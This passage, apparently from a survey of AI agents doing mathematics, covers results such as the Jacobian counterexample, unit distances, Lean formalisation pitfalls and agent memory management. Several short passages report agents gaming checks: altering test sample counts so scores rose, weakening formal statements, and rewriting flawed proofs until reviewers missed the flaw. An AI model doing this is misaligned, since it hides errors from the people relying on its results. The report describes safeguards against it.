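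Larger cases required too many conditions. The graph eventually found for t = 12 has 61 points, and directly ruling out every group of 12 unjoined points would take about 1.7 trillion conditions. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro instead wrote its own search code and found circulant graphs for every t from 6 to 12. The researchers then asked it for a general rule.

ChatGPT quickly found that each graph had 6t − 11 points, but the lists of distances had no obvious pattern, partly because different lists can describe the same graph. For instance, with 13 points on a circle, doubling the distances 1, 3 and 4 gives 2, 6 and 8, and a distance of 8 one way round is 5 the other way. The lists {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} therefore describe the same graph with its points relabelled. ChatGPT rewrote all the lists in a standard form and found a rule that fitted every example. The researchers had steered it away from approaches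 they considered unpromising.

ChatGPT-5.1 Pro couldn't prove the rule, but ChatGPT-5.4 Pro did and also found a simpler description. With m = t − 2, the graph has 6m + 1 points, and its distances are m and every integer from 2m + 1 to 3m.

Part of the proof shows that four points can't all be joined to each other. Suppose they were, and consider the four gaps between neighbouring points around the circle. The gaps add up to 6m + 1, and each is either m or at least 2m + 1. If two of them were at least 2m + 1, the total would be at least 6m + 2, which is too large. So at least three gaps equal m, and two of these must be next to each other. The points at either end of that pair are 2m apart, which is not an allowed distance, so they can't be joined.

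Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote a more detailed version of the proof, and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into over 1,000 lines of Lean in two attempts. The theorem gives a doubly saturated graph for s = 4 and every t ≥ 4, so there are infinitely many such graphs.

Przybocki and colleagues acknowledge that the problem suited these methods, because small cases were informative but hard to compute by hand, and the proof turned out to be elementary. For s = 3, they and ChatGPT found a similar rule for odd values of t from 17 upwards. The rule holds in every case up to t = 63, but they have not proved it.

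### Choosing the question

People supplied the question in all of this work. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts as one of five priorities for the field, but attempts so far are limited.

An agent can generate many conjectures and discard the false ones. Snopov and Magai cite a 2024 project by Chuharski and colleagues, who had language models propose conjectures in group theory and used GAP to look for counterexamples. This removes many bad conjectures, but it doesn't show whether the surviving ones are worth proving. For example, "The first n odd numbers never add up to 7" would survive any number of tests but is of no mathematical interest.

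Agents have done better at improving a question that someone else has started. Mathematicians gave Rethlas a rough conjecture about curves, which required the curve's genus g to be much larger than another number r. Rethlas proved it with the exact condition g ≥ r² + 1 and showed that another assumption was unnecessary. When they asked whether g had to be large at all, it found a counterexample with g = 2 and r = 36, using a result from a distant part of geometry. Przybocki and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Deep Think for any lower bound on the size of a doubly saturated graph, leaving the exact statement to the model. It proved that such a graph has at least 2s + 2t − 7 points. For s = 4 and t = 5 this gives 11, well below the true minimum of 19.

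Liu describes a case in which Rethlas didn't go beyond its instructions. The case involves two different conjectures about a polynomial attached to a matroid, a structure that generalises the idea of independent vectors. Researchers asked Rethlas, running GPT-5.6 Sol, only about the first, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. It didn't generalise the construction or notice its relevance to the second conjecture. The human authors did both, and their more general version refuted the two conjectures together.

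## What have agents discovered in mathematics, and how well has it been checked?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced claimed solutions to some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Some came from a single model answer, others from thousands of agents working in parallel. Some are also easier to check than others. A reader can confirm most of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, while confidence in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on software that checked about 17 million lines of Lean.

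### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three variables sends each point (x, y, z) to a point (F₁, F₂, F₃), where each F is a polynomial in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant combines the nine rates at which the three outputs change with the three inputs. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different points. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that it must.

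On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that refutes the conjecture. He had used Claude Fable 5 to find it. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives a version that differs only by rescaling the variables and outputs. With u = 1 − (2/3)xy, it is:

F₁ = u³z − y²(2u²/3 + 2u/9)

F₂ = xu²z + y(u² − 2u/3 − 2/9)

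F₃ = x + x²y + x³z

Anyone who wants to check this has to verify two things. One is that the determinant is constant. A computer algebra system can calculate it exactly, and every term containing a variable cancels, which leaves −1/9. The other is that the map has no inverse, and for this it is enough to find different inputs with the same output. Here are three:

| Input (x, y, z) | u | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
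|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1/8) | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 9/4, −13/4) | −1/2 | 13/32 − 9/32 = 1/8 | −13/16 + 13/16 = 0 | 1 + 9/4 − 13/4 = 0 |
| (−1, −9/4, −13/4) | −1/2 | 13/32 − 9/32 = 1/8 | 13/16 − 13/16 = 0 | −1 − 9/4 + 13/4 = 0 |

The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (1/8, 0, 0) back to all three points. Readers can check both steps without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the map. A single map is enough to refute the conjecture, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible map.

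Finding the map is much harder than checking it. A general map of degree seven in three variables has 360 coefficients, and 1,329 coefficients of its determinant must all be zero. For this reason, Terence Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to have found the example, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). Van den Essen, writing in September, could say only that Alpöge had used Claude to find it, so it is unclear whether the model ran any code. The question did come from a person. In his announcement, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about the conjecture.

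Van den Essen has worked on the problem since 1985 and wanted to know whether a person could have found the map. He fixed F₃ as above and assumed that F₁ and F₂ were at most linear in z, which makes the determinant a quadratic in z. He set the coefficients of z² and z to zero, required the remaining part to be constant, and made the simplest choice wherever he had one. This gave essentially the same map. The derivation uses only elementary mathematics, but he already knew that a counterexample existed, and a colleague's remark about Alpöge's third component had suggested where to start.

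*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) recounts that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that three days later Speyer explained the example geometrically, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao extended Speyer's construction to every dimension above two, with help from Claude Fable 5 and Codex, and verified the identities in exact arithmetic. These results do not settle the two-dimensional case.

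The result also led to others. After being told that the Jacobian conjecture was false, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced a four-variable counterexample to the related Gaussian moments conjecture with no further human intervention. Claude Fable 5, given that example, then found one with three variables (*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture*, 2026).

### Unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive value. In May, OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of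 n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

The conjecture is about how the number of unit-distance pairs grows with the number of points, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. Although people often call this result a counterexample too, checking it means following a proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) did that and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The nine mathematicians vouch for their own version and describe what they changed.

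If the points are complex numbers, two of them are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a collection of numbers with many such differences. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. These belong to a number field, a system of numbers closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The model's new step was to use an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields. Each field produces a lattice in many dimensions, and projecting part of it onto the plane gives the points. As the fields grow, the number of points and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially, and the exponent relating them stays above 1 by a fixed amount, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) improved on OpenAI's result, which had given no explicit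 value.

Much of the mathematics already existed, including the construction of the fields, which coding theorists had used for similar purposes. The model also made the argument harder than necessary by controlling many prime numbers at once, when Sawin noticed that one was enough.

As far as the record shows, an agent did not produce this result. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof for OpenAI.

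An agent system later reached a similar argument. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft had the same central structure as the earlier argument. The researchers already knew that this problem was within an AI system's reach, so the run is better evidence that the method is repeatable than that the harness can pick out solvable problems.

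### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the file declares. The statement may still differ from the theorem a mathematician intended, and translation errors can be easy to miss.

Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. They might write:

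```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
      p ≠ q ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4 := by
  sorry
```

In ordinary notation, the twin prime conjecture can be stated as the claim that, for any N, there are two different primes above N whose squared difference is at most 4. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 101 − 211 equals 0. Any two different primes above N therefore satisfy the Lean version if the smaller one comes first. An agent could prove that version in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open.

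The same kind of mistake can happen without Lean. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists conjectures that AI systems were reported to have disproved, and notes that the claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is reportedly invalid. The system had used a group with an infinite centre, and the conjecture excludes such groups.

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with safeguards against such errors. One subagent translates the statement into Lean, and another must confirm that the translation matches the source before work on the proof starts. The harness then keeps a copy of the approved statement, so that an agent that has trouble with the proof can't weaken the statement undetected. A third subagent looks for contradictory assumptions, which would make any conclusion provable.

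Cao and colleagues report that the system solved 11 open problems in two months of use by its developers and their collaborators. They have posted nine papers on the results. Two of the 11, both in number theory, have complete Lean proofs, and people took no part in finding either. One answers yes to a question from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue that includes many small conjectures. It asks whether every non-negative whole number n can be written as

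n = x(x + 1)/2 + y(3y + 1)/2 + z(5z + 1)/2

where x, y and z are also non-negative whole numbers. For example, 8 = 6 + 2 + 0. The harness started 137 subagents, some of which explored different strategies while others turned ideas into Python programs or searched for counterexamples. The Lean proof has over 3,500 lines.

The evidence for the rest is weaker. In several cases, the team formalized only its own theorems and assumed the published results that those theorems depend on. Other results have no Lean proof, including an inequality that the agents established by checking 40,320 cases with a program. People also contributed to most of the results in the other areas. In work on multiplying sparse polynomials, which have few non-zero terms, the system found an error in a published probability argument, and people and agents then worked out a correct method together.

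Left to Solve is a website where anyone can set a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to work on an open mathematical problem. Lean checks the submitted proofs. An 18-year-old engineering student in France launched the site on 26 November, and four days later it reported 2,616 solved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*. That total includes valid proofs of formal statements that mistranslated the original problems. The site puts these proofs in a separate category, and has others for proofs awaiting review and for results that were already known.

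Lean can't detect that a result is already known either. A list may count a problem as open only because its compilers haven't found the paper that solves it. Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* reports that most of the site's solved problems come from OEIS. Many of those conjectures may have received little attention before. The number of proofs Lean accepted is therefore a poor guide to how many new theorems the site has produced.

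### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a breakdown can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof holds up, it is by far the most important yet from an AI model.

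The Clay Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The construction leaves open whether a flow can break down without an external force.

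About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI then put as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. They ran on an unreleased model, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post of the same title.

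It is hard to say how much the agents relied on people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on a closely related problem about the Euler equations, and the pair had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its effort only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

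OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its agents may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably correct, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in the paper, which is the one readers are trying to learn from.

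On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without any outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate, which the pair had not yet released.

### Who confirms the statement?

In two more Millennium Prize claims, outside specialists checked whether the formal statement was the right one. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This is only the first part of the prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the Lean version,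 which is about a million lines long. The 1,147-page proof in ordinary language remained private, and the physicists said they did not claim to fully understand it.

The second claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. By his own account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some he was not yet expert in (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026).

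The next day, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was easier to check here because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and separate proof checkers validated the proof. A report four days later said that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, but it seems to have missed the certification. At the beginning of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

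### How many problems did the agents fail to solve?

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same internal model. The company had posed about 4,000 open problems and reported solving at least 372, according to Hindustan Times (2026). It supplied formal proofs for 127 of these and published the agents' reasoning for ten. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. The manuscripts had not been peer reviewed, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*.

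A list of solved problems says little about a system's reliability unless readers also know how many it attempted. These are the figures for several collections of open problems:

| System | Collection | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | OpenAI's own selection | about 4,000 | at least 372 | about 9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
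| AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean and uses Lean's error messages to guide its next attempt. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* puts its cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler version with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean could also prove all nine of the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Epoch AI, a research group, gives every model the same budget on its problem set.

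These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems, budgets and standards of proof differ. The problems also aren't a random sample of mathematics. But the percentages do show that agents failed on more than nine out of ten problems in every collection. OpenAI has not said which problems its model couldn't solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures cluster in certain fields or among the harder questions. The Navier–Stokes proof, one of the most famous results, also came from a wider set of attempts, as OpenAI had set its agents to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

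### Does solving problems produce understanding?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, 28 medallists and over 8,000 other people had signed it. They argue that AI companies use open problems as benchmarks, whereas for mathematicians solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Work on an unsolved problem often produces new methods and questions, but people may abandon the work before that happens if a company announces the answer first. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared getting the answer this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

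The medallists also object that when results appear very quickly, it becomes harder to check them, pick out what is new and connect them to earlier work. They add that announcing solutions before anyone can study them properly may hide plagiarism. Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) points out that the signatories don't reject AI, and that they accept it can speed up research.

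Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians value understanding as a means to solving problems, while others solve problems as a means to understanding, and he thinks the field has benefited from having both. He still believes mathematics faces a crisis. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models but has never paid him.

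In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully understand. He expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively too.

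Mathematicians quickly understood the two results from before the letter. Speyer explained the Jacobian counterexample within four days. A week after the unit distance proof appeared, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). This is some evidence against the strong claim that an AI solution closes a subject. It also weakens the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's remark that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing".

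Mathematicians had learned very little from the Navier–Stokes proof two weeks after its release. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans", but he thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting. Two weeks is a short time to understand a difficult 166-page paper. The proofs that people understood quickly were much shorter, and the people explaining them could concentrate on one result at a time.

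The medallists' most persuasive point is therefore the number of results. Nine mathematicians worked on the digested version of a single proof, while OpenAI's October release contains hundreds of proofs, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians in September and says it drew on the group's recommendations in deciding how to release these papers. It has also promised to fund conferences on the results. But according to NPR, the group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

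## How does an agent keep track of a long investigation?

Agents that work for days produce far more text than they can take in at once. According to *REMORY* (2026), current agents have context windows of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 million tokens. In one run described below, a group of agents wrote 31 million tokens, not counting the output of their tools.

Accuracy often drops well before the context window is full, a problem known as context rot. Models also use evidence less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt than at either end (*Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, 2026). Accuracy depends on the task as much as on the length. Frontier models can reliably find one phrase in a million tokens. But *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) found that GPT-5, with a window of 272,000 tokens, scored only 44% when the answer depended on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text.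 When the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries, it scored almost zero at 32,000 tokens.

### Fourteen steps at 95%

A long investigation also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it takes 14 independent steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

This assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices 80% of its mistakes and repeats a step until it sees nothing wrong. Each attempt then has a 95% chance of being right and a 1% chance of containing a mistake that goes unnoticed. The step ends up right with probability 0.95/0.96, and the chance for all 14 is

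(0.95/0.96)¹⁴ ≈ 0.86

Many steps in an exploration are harmless if they fail, since an unproductive search only wastes time. But one mistake can lead to others. An agent that wrongly rules out a hypothesis early on may misread everything that follows. To correct the mistake, it needs the original evidence, which may no longer be in its context.

### Summarising old context

The most common remedy is compaction. When the context reaches a set size, the model summarises its work and the harness replaces the old record with the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that this size is often 70% to 90% of the window.

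A summary can leave out something the agent still needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web research task in which a scheduled summary, written in the middle of the agent's reasoning, dropped four facts the agent had already verified. A summary can also present a guess as a finding. The system in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) therefore removes any entry that it can't trace to a tool's output or to earlier accepted memory. Even an accurate entry can go out of date, for example if it records a failing test that the agent has since fixed.

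*CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long runs that had succeeded, compacted each one partway through, and tested whether an agent could finish the task from there. Success averaged 56.7% across twelve models and reached 68.5% with Claude Opus 5. The summaries may not have caused all of the failures, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no meaningful difference for two models with million-token windows. No other strategy consistently beat the model's own summary, even when the harness saved the full old context to a file. But deleting the model's reasoning, or having a smaller model write the summary, lowered some models' scores on PaperBench by up to 20 points and left others unchanged. Earlier compaction may have had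 little effect because, in many coding tasks, the work survives in files that the agent can read again.

How much to keep also depends on the agent. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained context managers for four agents. The managers kept an average of 1,900 tokens for the agent running a DeepSeek model and 7,000 for the one running GLM, and they generally kept more for stronger agents.

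### Notes and rules in files

An agent can also write down its findings as it goes. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, March 2026) presents a framework for doing this with command-line coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The agent records each experiment's goal, hypothesis, method, results and next steps in a report. It lists open questions and unverified claims in a separate file, and saves each experiment in the project's version history. After a context reset, it rereads all three.

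The framework also gives the agent ten written rules, each based on a failure that the researchers had seen. These are five of them:

| Rule | Failure that prompted it |
|---|---|
| Never manipulate evaluation | The agent changed the number of test samples to save time, which happened to improve its score |
| Make it work before moving on | The agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", but the cause was a fixable bug |
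| Change one variable per experiment | The agent combined a successful change with a new idea, so nobody could tell which had helped |
| Record everything, including failures | The agent kept results only in its context and lost them at the next reset |
| Verify before claiming | The agent derived a plausible formula with an error in it, such as a missing factor of two |

In the longest session, an agent spent over 20 hours trying to improve Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. It ran more than 40 experiments and found two changes that together improved the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by about 5%. Because the agent had tested the changes separately, it could attribute about 3% to one and 2% to the other. It spent most of the session waiting for training runs, so the session is weaker evidence of sustained reasoning than its length suggests.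 Zimmer and colleagues report that the agent behaved better after they added the rules, but a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Subagents and a shared record

Subagents keep the main agent's context small by returning only short answers, and in NINJA this improved code search even with token use held about equal. But the main agent loses whatever a subagent leaves out of its answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents equal reasoning-token budgets for questions that require several linked facts. The single agents did as well or better with all three model families. Separate contexts probably help most when there is too much material for one context window, as in a large codebase, and less when the reasoning is the hard part.

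When dozens of agents work together, they also need a common record. Anthropic used agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements in a shared graph, from which the agents choose what to prove next. The agents finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens.

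The shared graph may not fully explain the result, because Prove2Me also sped up compilation and made existing theorems easier to find. Another advantage was that Lean can check each theorem before other agents build on it, which prevents a faulty proof from spoiling later work.

### Querying a long text by program

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive language models (RLMs) keep a long text out of the model's context. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and call another model on each piece. For example, to count the questions about people in a list of 10,000, it could write a loop that has a second model label each question, then count the matching labels. The labels stay in Python variables, and the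 main model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints.

If each round adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the main model has about K/c rounds. At 2,000 tokens per round, GPT-5's window would allow 136 rounds, each of which could start thousands of calls.

The table compares this method with others, using GPT-5 as the main model. The last column gives F1, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

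| Method | Questions about a codebase | Questions across 1,000 documents | Questions that need nearly every line | Questions that need nearly every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
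| RLM without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with calls to other models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better than the RLM on the first two tasks. The RLM was clearly better on questions about pairs, which require more comparisons than an agent can request one at a time. To save money, the summaries were written by GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, which also put them at a disadvantage.

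Letting the called models make calls of their own gave mixed results. It raised GPT-5's score on pairs to 76.0 at the deepest setting tested. With Qwen3-Coder, one extra level lowered accuracy on the task that needs nearly every line from 48% to 26%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to coding errors that spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reproduced the method with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks, but a second level reduced accuracy, and running time rose in one case from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

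All of these tests supply the long text at the start. An agent could store its own history in the same way, but it would still have to identify what to look for.

### Many runs at once

Running several agents in parallel keeps one agent's early mistake from affecting the others, but it takes more compute, and someone has to choose among the results. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding runs made it more likely that at least one had a correct answer, but that models were unreliable at picking it out. The combined audits of hidden behaviour had the same weakness. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), another agent searched the full records of the runs instead of comparing only their final answers. It could sometimes put together a correct answer that none of eight runs had reached.

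Choosing is easy when a program can score every result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 100 agents on such tasks, including formal proofs. All the agents used the same 27-billion-parameter model. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

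A simple calculation shows why small teams can win. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n independent attempts averages

μ + 1.54σ for n = 10, and μ + 2.51σ for n = 100

Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore adds about one standard deviation. If teamwork raises the average score by more than that without changing the spread, ten teams will beat 100 individuals. One large team may have a high average too, but it gets only one attempt.

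### A workspace that keeps its failures

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines several of these remedies. A mathematician first agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent. Other agents then work on the goals in parallel, each with subagents for tasks such as searching the literature or writing code, and they store everything in shared files. Their main output is a working paper, with margin notes that show where a claim came from or which step the reviewing agents still dispute. The system also keeps records of failed attempts and marks them as failures.

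That record helped Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who used the system on an open problem in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, which he would not have seen if the system had returned only successful results. He thought its strategy was clever and realised how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof.

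On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard research problems, the system solved 23 of 48 (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19% in a standard harness. Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see the problems. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the standard harness had a token limit and the system did not. Later models have scored higher than 48%.

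Reviews can also fail when an agent that can't repair an argument rewrites it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each revision. Zheng and colleagues report that early users learned to recognise these cases and trust the output less.

### 650 ideas and 60 subagents

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, and none of them worked. Sumner, who had directed the Bun port and is not a mathematician, told it to try again, and it then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. In August 2026, some news reports, including one by RBC-Ukraine, merged the two attempts and described 60 Claude subagents trying 650 ideas in a day and a half.

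The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. The agents didn't prove it, but they raised the proportion of these zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The failed attempts took up half of the subagents but didn't fill the contexts of the agents that made progress.

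Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the result, and Claude formalized it in Lean with help from another employee. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed it by a different method and extended it. The subagents had downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, but Anthropic later revised its post to credit earlier work by Aryan that it had originally omitted. Anthropic describes no comparable run that started without the 650 failures, so it is unclear whether they helped.

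### What a new session doesn't know

Between sessions, files preserve an agent's results and a notebook can preserve its variables, but the agent loses the reasons for its decisions unless it writes them down. *REMORY* adds a neural network that keeps a learned record alongside a written summary, and reports consistent gains for two models. However, people can't inspect such a record as easily as a file.

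A written record can also be too long for people to use. Alpöge said that his work with AI on the full Riemann hypothesis produced more than 250,000 pages, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

Research groups also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which instrument gives odd readings or why someone abandoned a promising method years ago. New members pick this up by working with colleagues, but an agent has to be told. Gergely Bérczi, another early user of the AI co-mathematician, gave it a prepared note with the background to his problem, the known methods and a hint from an earlier attempt with AlphaEvolve that had only partly worked.

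Some indirect evidence suggests that such knowledge matters. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the planning decisions, and that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject well. But the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, and expertise includes much that is in textbooks. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents reliably violated expectations that seemed too obvious to state, such as recording their results. The researchers could add a rule after seeing the failure, but a group may not realise that it relies on an unwritten habit until an agent breaks it.

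## Can an agent carry a research question from start to finish?

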